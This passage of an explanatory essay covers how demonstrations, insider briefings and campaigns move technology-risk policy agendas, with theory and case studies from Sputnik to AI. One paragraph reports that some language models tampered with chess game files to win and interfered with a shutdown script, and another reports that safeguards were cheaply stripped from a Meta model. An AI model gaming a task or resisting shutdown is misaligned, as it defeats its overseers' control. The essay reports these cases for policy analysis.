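# How public advocacy and demonstrations of capability shift policy agendas on technology risk

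## What a policy agenda is and how to tell that it has moved

A policy agenda is the set of problems that officials are giving serious attention to at a given time. The definition comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, and introductory textbooks such as Maricopa Community Colleges' *Agendas and Agenda Setting* still use it. Agendas are short because far more problems demand solutions than officials have the attention or resources to take up, a limit that Signé (2026) describes in local, national and global government in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*.

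Possible explanations for why some risks of new technology reach the policy agenda and others do not include demonstrations of capability, insider engagement and public campaigns. A demonstration of capability is a public event, product, test or experiment that shows what a technology can do. Insider engagement is influence through private access to officials and company leaders, by briefing them, advising them or drafting text for them. A public campaign seeks influence from outside, through protests, petitions, open letters, media work or pressure at elections.

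Comparing these influences requires distinguishing four things that can move, because an advocate who reports that a campaign "worked" may mean any of them. Public concern is how much ordinary people worry about a risk. Official attention is the time officials give the risk in hearings, speeches and meetings. The range of acceptable proposals is what a politician can back without looking extreme. Enacted rules are the statutes, orders and regulations in force. A legislature can hold twenty hearings and pass no law, and an agency can issue a rule on a subject that few voters have heard of.

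### Three streams and a policy window

Kingdon wanted to know why an idea comes to be taken seriously when it does. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) traces his answer to the "garbage can" model of decision-making in universities, developed by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen. In that model, problems, solutions and choices develop more or less independently, and a decision depends on which of them happen to come together, rather than on people identifying a problem, comparing solutions and then choosing. Kingdon applied this idea to the US federal government, where he conducted 247 interviews between 1976 and 1979, according to SuperSummary's guide to his book.

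Kingdon described three streams. In the problem stream, problems of every kind compete for officials' attention, which shifts abruptly from one to the next, sometimes after a focusing event (a sudden, rare and visibly harmful or threatening event). In the policy stream, specialists circulate proposals and revise them until their colleagues find them affordable and workable, a slow process he called softening up. The politics stream includes the national mood, changes of government, and pressure from parties and interest groups, all of which affect whether those in power have a motive to act.

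A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that change is possible. Because attention shifts faster than proposals can be drafted, a proposal usually has to exist before the problem becomes urgent. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who keep a solution ready and look for a problem to attach it to. They can prepare for a window but cannot open one at will, and he likened them to "surfers waiting for the big wave".

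The influences on technology policy roughly fit this scheme. A striking demonstration adds to the problem stream, insiders do much of their work in the policy stream, and a campaign acts on the politics stream. But a private briefing can also alert an official to a problem, and an open letter can include a draft rule. If Kingdon is right that the streams must meet, a demonstration without a proposal is unlikely to lead to a law, and so is a well-drafted proposal in a year when nobody in power wants it.

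Kingdon's streams are better treated as a list of things to look for than as proof of what caused a policy change, because after a law has passed it is easy to find a problem, a proposal and some political will, and to say that a window had opened. Cairney and Jones found that most studies in this tradition engage only superficially with wider policy theory. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis accept the complaint that researchers have failed to define and measure the main concepts consistently, and report a later effort to turn them into shared, testable hypotheses.

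### Long quiet and sudden jumps

The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones followed whole policy areas over decades and found long periods of near standstill broken by bursts of change. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term borrowed from a theory of how species evolve. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) explains the pattern by the limits of attention. A government cannot debate every issue in the open, so it leaves most of them to small communities of specialists in agencies, legislative committees and interested industries. These communities can handle thousands of issues at once, making small adjustments with little publicity, while the president and Congress as a whole can handle only a few at a time.

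Baumgartner and Jones call such a community a policy monopoly when one interest dominates it. A policy monopoly depends on a favourable public image, which civilian nuclear power in the United States had for as long as people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse when opponents linked nuclear power with danger and environmental damage. A new image draws in people who had felt they had no business in the field, and their arrival attracts more attention, which brings in still more people. During such a period, a small change in circumstances can produce a large change in policy, and the institutions created then often remain after the attention has gone.

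Spending records provide a test of this account. If governments adjusted smoothly to events, yearly budget changes should follow a bell curve. Baumgartner and colleagues plotted the annual changes in sixty categories of US federal spending from fiscal year 1947 to 2003. They found more tiny changes and more very large ones than a bell curve would contain, and fewer moderate ones.

Kingdon describes proposals developing slowly among specialists before anyone adopts them, but on Baumgartner and Jones's account an issue can jump to a body with no commitment to the existing policy, whose members need much less persuading to accept a radical proposal. Cairney and Jones regard the two accounts as compatible, and each may hold for different cases.

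Jumps also make causes harder to identify. Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy to a pile of sand on which grains fall at a steady rate. Most landslides are small and a few are huge, but an ordinary grain can start a huge one. An event that comes just before a surge of hearings may therefore be the cause, or it may be an ordinary event that came when policy was already about to shift. Baumgartner and colleagues concede that their theory does not help predict when a particular issue will jump.

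### What the Overton window describes

The Overton window is the range of policies a politician can back at a given time without being treated as extreme. Joseph Overton, an executive at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the mid-1990s. Lehman (2009), then the centre's president, recalled that Overton arranged the possible policies on a subject along a vertical line from less free to more free, so that nobody would confuse it with left and right. In education, the line runs from compulsory federal schooling for every child to no government role at all, and politicians cluster in a range between the two. Lehman and his colleagues gave the idea its present name, and Lehman built a presentation around it after Overton died in 2003.

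The Overton window can slide, widen or narrow. Americans once wrote a ban on alcohol into federal law, but today virtually no politician would propose one. The Mackinac Center's *A Brief Explanation of The Overton Window* gives a thin account of what causes such shifts. It attributes most of them to "the slow evolution of societal values and norms", but allows that a rare politician can shift the window alone and that mistakes and falsehoods can also shift it. Lehman thought that politicians mostly react to the window, and that policy follows politics, which follows social change. His view describes the order of events but leaves open whether a product, a briefing or a march started them.

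"The Overton window moved" means that a demand became respectable, so it can't also explain why that happened. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a warning about the race to superintelligence. His post drew more than 100 million views within days, against 6.1 million for a very similar post by someone resigning from OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, wrote that the window was "for some reason" more open than ever. The reasons he then discussed were all separate from the window itself: the growing opposition to data centres that year, the speed with which colleagues backed Coxon, and an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true.

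### How to measure each of the four

Researchers most often measure public concern with a question that George Gallup introduced in the 1930s, which asks people to name the most important problem facing the country. *Stability and change in the public's policy agenda* (Yildirim, 2022) draws on nearly a million American answers from 1939 to 2015. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) concludes that the answers mostly reflect how bad a problem seems at the moment, and that an effective measure of an issue's importance "remains elusive". *Measuring issue salience in British elections* (Johns, 2010) shows that respondents can take a similar British question to mean either what matters to them or what tops the national agenda. If they take it the second way, their answers partly reflect news coverage. The political science site Good Authority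 also points out that a recession or a pandemic can push immigration out of voters' minds although nothing about immigration has changed. A technology risk can likewise fall in the polls while people worry about it as much as before. Asking people directly how worried they are about the risk avoids this problem, but they report high levels of worry about almost anything unpleasant.

Official attention is easier to count. Researchers code hearings, speeches and parliamentary questions by subject and add them up by year. A count of hearings leaves out what was said in them, so a session celebrating a technology may score the same as one on its dangers. It also leaves out private meetings, where insider engagement takes place.

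The range of acceptable proposals has no comparable measure. Bills are the usual evidence, but a single bill is weak evidence because one legislator in a safe seat can introduce almost anything. Better indicators are the number of sponsors, their spread across parties, and how supporters of the idea fare at the next election. Even these miss politicians who would accept a proposal but keep quiet until others have spoken, a situation that can lead to a preference cascade.

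Statutes and executive orders show what governments have enacted, but counting them gives a minor amendment the same weight as a sweeping act and does not show whether anyone enforces either. Laws also take time to pass, and attention may have faded by then.

Bryan Jones, Heather Larsen-Price and John Wilkerson compared several of these measures in the second of the *Essays on Policy Dynamics*. For each subject, they compared the share of Americans naming it as a problem each year with the volume of government activity on it in the decades after the Second World War. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 that they have no linear relation.

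| Government activity | Average, all subjects | Energy | Science and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the Union speeches | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Congressional hearings | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Bills introduced | 0.30 | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| Executive orders | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Statutes | 0.13 | 0.38 | −0.09 |

On average, public priorities are reflected in what presidents and Congress discuss, but much less in what becomes law. The three researchers attribute this to institutional friction, the number of hurdles between a demand and a decision. Bevan and Jennings (2012), in *Representation, Agendas and Institutions*, found the same ordering in American and British data from 1951 to 2003, with speeches following public priorities more closely than the channels with more friction. Still, hearings seem to contribute to legislation. On energy, multiplying the link between public concern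 and hearings by the link between hearings and statutes gives 0.33. This is close to the 0.38 observed directly between concern and statutes, which is what one would expect if concern led to statutes through hearings.

The last column of the table bears most directly on technology risk. Presidents spoke more about science and technology when more people named it as a leading problem, but hearings, bills and statutes were almost unrelated to those answers. Jones, Larsen-Price and Wilkerson suspect that policymakers are freer to weigh things other than public opinion on subjects the public ranks low, which would leave insiders more room to influence policy. The evidence is weak, since Americans have seldom ranked science and technology among the country's leading problems, and many technology risks fall under energy, health or the environment. The researchers also could not tell whether officials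 follow the public, the public follows officials, or both respond to the same events.

### The attribution problem

The difficulty is worse for a single episode. Suppose that on 3 March a company releases a program that can copy anyone's voice from a few seconds of speech. On 12 March four hundred scientists publish an open letter asking for a licensing law. On 20 March two former officials privately brief the staff of a legislative committee. The legislature holds two hearings on synthetic voices between January and March, and six between April and June.

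The company's critics will say that the product frightened legislators, the letter's organisers will point to its press coverage, and the former officials will recognise their own questions in the hearing transcripts. All of them may be right. Half the letter's signatures may have come because of the launch, and the committee staff may have asked for the briefing because of the letter. If the launch supplied the problem, the letter the pressure and the briefing a workable proposal, the number of hearings might have stayed at two had any one of them been missing. In that case credit can't sensibly be divided into shares that add up to the whole, but we can still ask what would have happened without a given event, and that question can be answered.

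In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans calling it the most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it rose together, while many American cities experienced disorder. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Even with decades of data, Baumgartner and colleagues judged it impossible to say which of the three trends was the primary cause.

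Timing can at least rule out some explanations. If the committee chair invited witnesses on 1 March, before the letter and the briefing, neither of them prompted the hearing, although the chair may have known that the product was coming. Records of when officials made a decision are more useful here than the dates of the hearings.

A stronger test compares places or people exposed to an event with those that were not. A neighbouring country where newspapers printed the letter but the company did not sell the program allows a partial test of the launch's effect. Comparing the briefed committee with one that nobody briefed does the same for the briefing, but briefers tend to choose committees that are already interested, so the briefed committee might have held more hearings anyway. News of a launch also crosses borders, which makes a wholly unexposed country hard to find.

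Officials' accounts, in interviews, emails or memoirs, can reveal private briefings that left no public trace and what a committee chair had in mind when scheduling a hearing. But officials have reason to say they were persuaded by evidence rather than pressure, and advocates have reason to claim credit, often because their funders are listening. Kingdon also found in his interviews that every source of an idea had an earlier source, so the search for an origin never ended.

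Randomised trials address selection bias. A researcher can draw lots to decide which legislators' offices receive a briefing, or which districts receive a campaign's leaflets, so that the two groups differ only by chance at the start, and then compare what they do. Such trials suit briefings and messages far better than product launches, which reach a whole country at once. They also usually measure what individuals think or do days or weeks later, rather than changes in the single agenda that a legislature shares. And offices that received the briefing talk to offices that did not, which makes the effect on the agenda harder to isolate.

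## How a demonstration of capability reaches the agenda

Most of what researchers know about demonstrations comes from case studies. A demonstration usually reaches the policy agenda in four steps. First, someone shows what a technology can do. The press and officials then learn of it at about the same time. Next, someone persuades others that it is a problem, though they could as easily see it as a triumph or a curiosity. Finally, someone offers a proposal that officials can adopt.

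Telling officials and reporters at the same time matters because officials can easily keep private news quiet. An official who alone hears of a security flaw can fix it, refer it to a committee or forget it. If reporters have the story the same morning, the official has to answer questions about it, and so do colleagues who had never followed the subject. Baumgartner and Jones argue that small communities of specialists handle most issues, but here those specialists learn of the problem no earlier than anyone else.

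Even when a demonstration is widely reported, people can disagree about what problem it reveals. They could cite a machine that reads encrypted messages to argue for stronger encryption, or for restricting who can obtain such machines. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* describes how policy entrepreneurs use stories to define what an event means, and then argue for changes that would prevent it from happening again.

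### Birkland's focusing events

Kingdon listed crises, disasters, powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences among the things that draw attention to a problem. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland narrowed the idea so that it could be tested. He defined a focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, and one that people can reasonably see as harmful or as a sign of possible greater harm. The harm falls, or could fall, mainly on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland called such events "potential" focusing events because many of them attract little attention.

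Most demonstrations of technology hurt nobody, but they can meet the definition by revealing a possible future harm. Signé writes that officials can come to recognise a problem through public feedback on existing programmes or through major events. A new technology usually has no programme for the public to give feedback on, so events may matter more for new technologies than for older subjects.

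Birkland compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. Congress reacted differently to earthquakes and hurricanes, although both kill people and destroy property. Seismologists and engineers had formed a professional community whose members came to hearings with proposals for reducing the damage from the next earthquake. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief after they struck.

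A proposal that is already under discussion can pass quickly after an accident. By 1989 Congress had failed for fourteen years to agree on a law about liability for oil spills. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska that March, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 had less concrete results. Opponents of nuclear power were well organised, but so were the industry's defenders, and the debate was already heated. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change which issues dominate a policy area, and that groups often try to expand or contain an issue after an event. Birkland added in a 2018 workshop paper that an event gives advocates a more effective argument.

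Birkland began with events and looked for their effects, so his evidence includes events that had no effect. But it can't fully separate the effect of an organised group from that of earlier concern, since people organise around hazards they already take seriously. His cases were also disasters with visible damage, whereas officials who respond to a demonstration are acting on damage that critics can say will never happen.

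### Sputnik and the demand to catch up

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Both superpowers had announced plans for a satellite two years earlier, but few Americans expected to come second. Amateur radio operators could pick up Sputnik's signal, and the rocket that launched the satellite could also carry a warhead to North America. On 9 October, President Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened hearings on satellites and missiles on 25 November.

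Several groups already had proposals when Sputnik was launched. The armed services wanted missiles, and scientists wanted money for research. Supporters of federal aid to education had failed for years to get a general bill through Congress, where it met objections over racial segregation, church schools and federal control. Carl Elliott, a congressman from Alabama, was holding hearings on student aid before the launch. Afterward, people who wanted to change American schools said Sputnik had revealed problems in them, though it had revealed nothing about schools. Supporters of federal aid put the word "defense" in the title of their bill, and Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act in September 1958. It paid for student loans and for better teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages.

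The United States also spent heavily on missiles and, within a year, created NASA, its civilian space agency, and the military research agency now called DARPA. Limits on weapons in space took far longer, with the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, opening for signature in January 1967.

Sputnik led to a race because a rival had demonstrated the capability. When a rival shows a new capability, people most naturally conclude that their own country is behind and needs to catch up. South Korea reacted this way in March 2016, after AlphaGo, a program built by the British company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. Two days after the last game, the government announced about a trillion won of spending on AI over five years. Commentators again made comparisons to Sputnik in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American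 ones. Demonstrating a dangerous capability to encourage restraint is therefore risky, because part of the audience may want the capability for itself.

### Dolly and the flu experiments

Scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh produced Dolly, a sheep cloned from a cell of an adult animal, in July 1996. The *Observer* newspaper broke the story on 23 February 1997. The next day President Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which he had set up in 1995, for a report within ninety days. On 4 March he barred the use of federal money for cloning human beings and asked private laboratories to hold off as well. Governments were responding to the prospect of human cloning, which nobody had done.

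The commission recommended a federal ban on creating a child by cloning, but Congress has never enacted one. Almost all members opposed cloning babies, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research, which opponents of abortion wanted to ban and scientists and patients' groups wanted to protect. The House of Representatives voted to ban both in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate passed neither bill. Broad agreement against cloning babies did not produce a law because organised groups on both sides cared more about embryo research. In Britain, ministers thought that an existing law covered cloning until a court ruled otherwise in November 2001. Parliament then passed a ban on cloning babies within three weeks.

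Dolly took governments by surprise, but a specialist panel already existed to advise on the flu experiments announced in 2011. Laboratories led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the US government had created in 2004, advised journals to leave out key details. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a sixty-day pause in such work. The pause, which resembled the one biologists had observed before the Asilomar conference of 1975, ended up lasting a year.

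The advisory board changed its mind in March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in full by June. Meanwhile the US government issued a policy for reviewing the risks of research it funds. Its strongest measure came in October 2014, when it paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. Federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax, flu and smallpox samples earlier that year, and critics of the research had organised in July to demand a halt. The accidents made the critics' concerns about the flu experiments more urgent, and it is not clear that either the experiments or the accidents alone would have led to the pause.

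| Demonstration | Official response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sputnik (October 1957) | US Senate hearings | 7 weeks |
| | Law creating NASA | 10 months |
| | National Defense Education Act | 11 months |
| | Outer Space Treaty opens for signature | 9 years |
| Dolly (February 1997) | US president requests a report | 1 day |
| | Bar on US federal money for human cloning | 9 days |
| | European protocol against human cloning opens for signature | 11 months |
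| | British statute | Nearly 5 years |
| | US federal ban | None |
| H5N1 (September 2011) | Advice to withhold details | 3 months |
| | US policy on reviewing funded research | 6 months |
| | Pause in US funding | 3 years |

The fastest responses came from executives using powers they already had, mostly over public money. Statutes took longer, as one would expect given the obstacles between getting attention for an issue and passing a law. The American laws of 1958 passed comparatively quickly, perhaps because they provided money and prohibited very little.

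### Demonstrations staged to persuade

People who stage a demonstration choose what to show, when to show it and whom to embarrass. They usually have a remedy in mind before they start.

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American group that campaigns for civil liberties online, built a machine to break the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government had adopted in 1977 and that banks relied on. DES keys are 56 bits long, which allows about 72 quadrillion of them, and the machine tried one after another at high speed. It cost less than $250,000, and that July it found the key to a message in 56 hours, winning a public contest. American officials had maintained that DES was strong enough for business, while restricting exports of anything stronger.

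The foundation had been fighting those restrictions for years and was backing a lawsuit against them. Software companies were lobbying Congress, where bills to loosen the rules were already circulating. In September 1998 the White House let companies export 56-bit products, including those that used the cipher the machine had just broken. To export them, companies no longer had to promise to build in a way for the government to recover the keys. The government relaxed the rules much further in January 2000.

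It is hard to say how much of this the machine caused. The government had begun looking for a successor to DES in January 1997, eighteen months before the contest, and adopted one in 2001. Industry pressure on exports would have continued anyway. The machine's clearest effect was to refute the official argument that only a government could afford to break DES.

The remote Jeep hack had a more immediate result. On 21 July 2015, *WIRED* described how two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, had taken control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while the magazine's reporter drove it on a highway near St. Louis. They worked the wipers and radio from a house miles away, then cut the transmission. Three days later, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Miller and Valasek had told the company about the flaw about nine months earlier, and it had already prepared a software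 update, which owners had to install themselves or have a dealer install.

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill on car security and privacy on the day the article appeared, so they must have drafted it beforehand. Markey had questioned car makers about hacking in 2013 and published a critical report in February 2015. I Am The Cavalry, a volunteer group of security researchers, had proposed a safety programme to the industry in the summer of 2014. Although advocates and a text were ready, the bill never came to a vote. The recall needed no new law, because federal regulators already had authority over safety defects. In October 2016 they added non-binding guidance on car security. Binding rules came from a United Nations vehicle regulation, which countries adopted in 2020 and the European Union began to apply in 2022.

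In February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and ran them through products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. The error rate never exceeded 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini had already founded a campaign group, the Algorithmic Justice League. She and Gebru sent the companies their results before publication.

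A follow-up by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini compared the three audited companies with two that the audit had left out, a comparison that most of these cases lack. Within seven months, all three audited companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, which were not in the audit, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group. Nobody had measured those two companies earlier, so they may have been improving as well, but the gap is what one would expect if being named publicly had prompted the other three to improve.

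In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) aimed a demonstration at legislators. For $12.33 it used Amazon's face recognition service to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members. About 39 per cent of the false matches were people of colour, who made up roughly 20 per cent of Congress. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence setting of 80 per cent, when the company recommended at least 95 per cent for police work. The ACLU could reply that police forces could use the default too.

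Several members of Congress wrote to Amazon's chief executive at once, and a House committee held hearings the following year, but Congress passed no law. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own agencies from using face recognition. The ACLU had been promoting a model ordinance on police surveillance since 2016. In August 2019, while California was considering a bill against face recognition in police body cameras, the ACLU repeated the test on the state's legislators and found 26 false matches among 120 people. The governor signed the bill in October, but its ban lasted only three years. Amazon stopped selling its face recognition service to police in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd and almost two years after the test on Congress.

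### Similar demonstrations that changed little

These demonstrations are all famous largely because of what happened afterwards, so judging the mechanism by them alone would overstate how often it works. A partial remedy is to look for an earlier demonstration that showed much the same capability but drew little response.

A demonstration can fail to reach the agenda even when a similar one later succeeds. On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental missile, the type of rocket that launched Sputnik six weeks later. The missile was arguably worse military news than the satellite, but many in the West doubted the announcement, and no national inquiry followed. In March 1996, before Dolly, the Roslin Institute announced two sheep cloned from embryonic cells, Megan and Morag, and governments barely responded. In June 1997 thousands of volunteers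 pooled their computers to find a DES key, but the official position on the cipher did not change.

The closest match is in cars, where researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, showed in 2010 and 2011 that they could take control of a car, including its brakes, first through a physical connection and then remotely. They told the manufacturer, General Motors, in private and left its name out of their papers. General Motors issued no recall and took about five years to fully fix the flaw. Miller and Valasek, by contrast, named the make, put a journalist in the driving seat and let him film the demonstration.

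Visibility and a named culprit seem to account for much of the difference in that case. The other pairs are less clean comparisons. Dolly was a bigger scientific advance than Megan and Morag, because most biologists had doubted that an adult cell could produce a whole animal. An early demonstration may also prepare the ground for a later one, as when Miller and Valasek hacked two cars from inside and Markey then questioned car makers in 2013. Some striking results had no famous sequel. Canadian researchers, for example, rebuilt horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA they had ordered from a company. Biosecurity experts raised the alarm when the news became public in 2017, but for the rest of the decade the US government still relied on voluntary guidance for companies that sell DNA.

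A huge audience does not guarantee attention from politicians either. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues examined party leaders' Facebook posts since 2020 and the main parties' latest election programmes in the United States, Germany and Italy. AI and automation were not prominent in either, even though ChatGPT had been released to the public in November 2022. Officials may still have been working on AI outside party campaigning.

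### Experiments on seeing what AI can do

If demonstrations work by changing minds, people who see what AI can do should want more regulation. Surveys fit that expectation. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, reported that Americans who know more about current AI capabilities are more likely to support stronger regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a similar link across seven countries and no effect of political ideology. But the knowledge may not have caused the support, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

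Experiments can separate the two, and the clearest result so far points the other way. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age adults in Britain in July 2023. Each completed three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complicated passage. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen 504 to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to use it. The researchers had predicted that users would become more afraid for their jobs and more hostile to AI.

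People who used ChatGPT felt no more at risk of losing their jobs. They were more likely to think that AI benefits society, less likely to see it as a threat to humanity, and less likely to support government limits on its use. But they became more favourable to progressive social policies. The researchers suggest that users expected to gain from AI themselves but thought that others might lose. They had not registered this explanation in advance.

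Using a helpful tool also demonstrates its capability, and apparently reassures people. Everyone in the sample already had a ChatGPT account, which probably excluded the most wary. A press release from the University of St.Gallen, where Haslberger works, cautions that the study took place when such tools were new, and that people may see more risk to their own jobs as AI becomes more powerful. Editing emails is also unlike watching a machine break a cipher. The result counts against the idea that any contact with capability creates demand for rules, but it offers little evidence about people who see a capability that frightens them.

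Massimo Anelli and colleagues came closer to testing a demonstration in that sense by showing workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. Battiston and colleagues, citing the unpublished manuscript, report that the videos affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. They do not report whether support for the restrictions rose or fell. Older experiments with written information had mixed results. Haslberger and colleagues describe two from 2022, one in which information about technological risks increased support for slowing technological change, and another in which information about automation changed people's factual beliefs but none of their policy preferences.

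Battiston and colleagues ran an experiment on the step after a demonstration, when someone tells the audience what it means. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in three countries. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation from a fictitious politician, and the rest read nothing. Among those who read nothing, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

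General demand for action translated only loosely into support for particular measures. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulating or breaking up large technology companies. The pessimistic statement had no clear effect on willingness to sign a petition, and the other two reduced it by about three percentage points. Around 43 per cent of all participants said they would sign, but only about 3 per cent signed on the petition website. When the researchers recontacted 2,991 participants about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention.

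This fading suggests that relying on a single shock is risky for a campaign. If a demonstration's effect on the public fades as quickly as the effect of these statements did, a proposal has to be ready within weeks. The comparison is imperfect because a few paragraphs on a screen are a weak stimulus and a real event stays in the news for longer. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered in June 2026, may provide stronger evidence. It is designed to assign people at random to one of three video conditions and measure outcomes that include support for AI-specific regulation. The registration contains no results.

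### Showing AI to officials

Evidence about officials is thinner. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. Support for government oversight of AI rose among Republican officials over that period, and by 2023 a majority favoured it. ChatGPT may well have caused the change, but press coverage, open letters or colleagues' arguments could also have done so, and there was no comparison group of officials who hadn't been exposed to any of these.

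Some organisations now take demonstrations directly to officials. CivAI, a Californian non-profit, builds interactive examples of misuse and shows them to policymakers. One is a program that writes a convincing fraudulent email from a person's public profile. Palisade Research, also in California, designs experiments whose results are easy to explain. In 2025 it reported that some language models, told to win at chess against a much stronger program, tampered with the files that recorded the game. It also reported that some models interfered with a script that was about to shut them down.

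Others have presented demonstrations to policymakers in person. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took a box of test tubes to a White House meeting to illustrate how a chatbot might help someone start a pandemic. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, included measures on biological risk. In September 2023 Tristan Harris, a campaigner against harmful technology, told senators at a closed forum how cheaply his colleagues had removed the safeguards from a model published by Meta, so that it would answer questions about biological weapons. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that the same information was available online. Both men accepted that the model had produced the answers but disagreed about whether this made it dangerous.

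The evidence that such demonstrations change policy is anecdotal. It consists of briefings held, press coverage, officials' remarks and later rules, usually reported by people who want the demonstrations to continue. A group with more requests than it can meet could get better evidence by randomly choosing which offices see the demonstration first.

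## How private concern turns public in a preference cascade

People who worry about a technology often keep quiet because speaking up could lose them friends, a promotion or votes. Preference falsification is publicly expressing a view one doesn't hold for fear of social or professional penalties. In a preference cascade, each person who voices a hidden view makes it less risky for the next person to do so. When many officials or engineers hide the same concern, it can become public quickly even though hardly anyone has changed their mind.

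The economist Timur Kuran used preference falsification to explain why revolutions surprise even their leaders. Kuran (1989) recalls in *Sparks and prairie fires* that the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure sixteen months before his monarchy ended. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who would soon replace the Shah, told close associates that he expected the Shah to survive the unrest.

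In Kuran's model, a person whose private view is x picks the public position y that maximizes R(y) + N(y|x). R is the reward in reputation for taking that position, and it grows with the number of people who already take it. N is the comfort of being honest, which is greatest when y equals x. People don't consider whether their own choice will change the outcome, since one voice among thousands has barely any effect. While the opposition looks small, even people who dislike the government support it in public. As the opposition appears to grow, those who dislike the government most switch sides first, which makes the opposition larger still. Sincere supporters hold out longest, and some supporters of the Shah of Iran did so at great risk even after he had fallen.

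In *Now out of Never*, Kuran applied the idea to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their dislike of their governments misled even themselves about the chances of an uprising. In an interview with Persuasion, he cited Brexit and Donald Trump's 2016 election as similar surprises. The theory fits such cases a little too easily, because after any upset one can say that people had been hiding their views, and the lack of earlier signs can't count against the claim. Testing the theory requires measuring private views before an upset happens.

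### Thresholds and a committee of ten

Kuran's model explains why people wait for one another. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already worked out when they stop waiting. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), he gave each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. He imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person at 0 breaks a window, the person at 1 joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person at 1, the riot stops at one broken window. The two crowds differ by only one person, but a newspaper would probably describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens.

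The average threshold does not reveal this sensitivity. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve centred on 25. If the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary, is just under 12.2, about six people end up rioting. If it is slightly higher, nearly everyone does.

The same arithmetic applies to speech. Suppose ten members of a legislative committee privately want a licensing law for a new technology. Each will say so publicly once a certain number of colleagues have, and their thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Let F(r) be the share of members willing to speak once a share r has spoken. If a share r has spoken by one round, a share F(r) will have spoken by the next, so the share stops changing when F(r) = r. The member with a threshold of 0 speaks first, which makes r equal to 0.1. Nobody has a threshold of 1, so F(0.1)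 is also 0.1, and the process stops with only one member asking for a law that all ten want.

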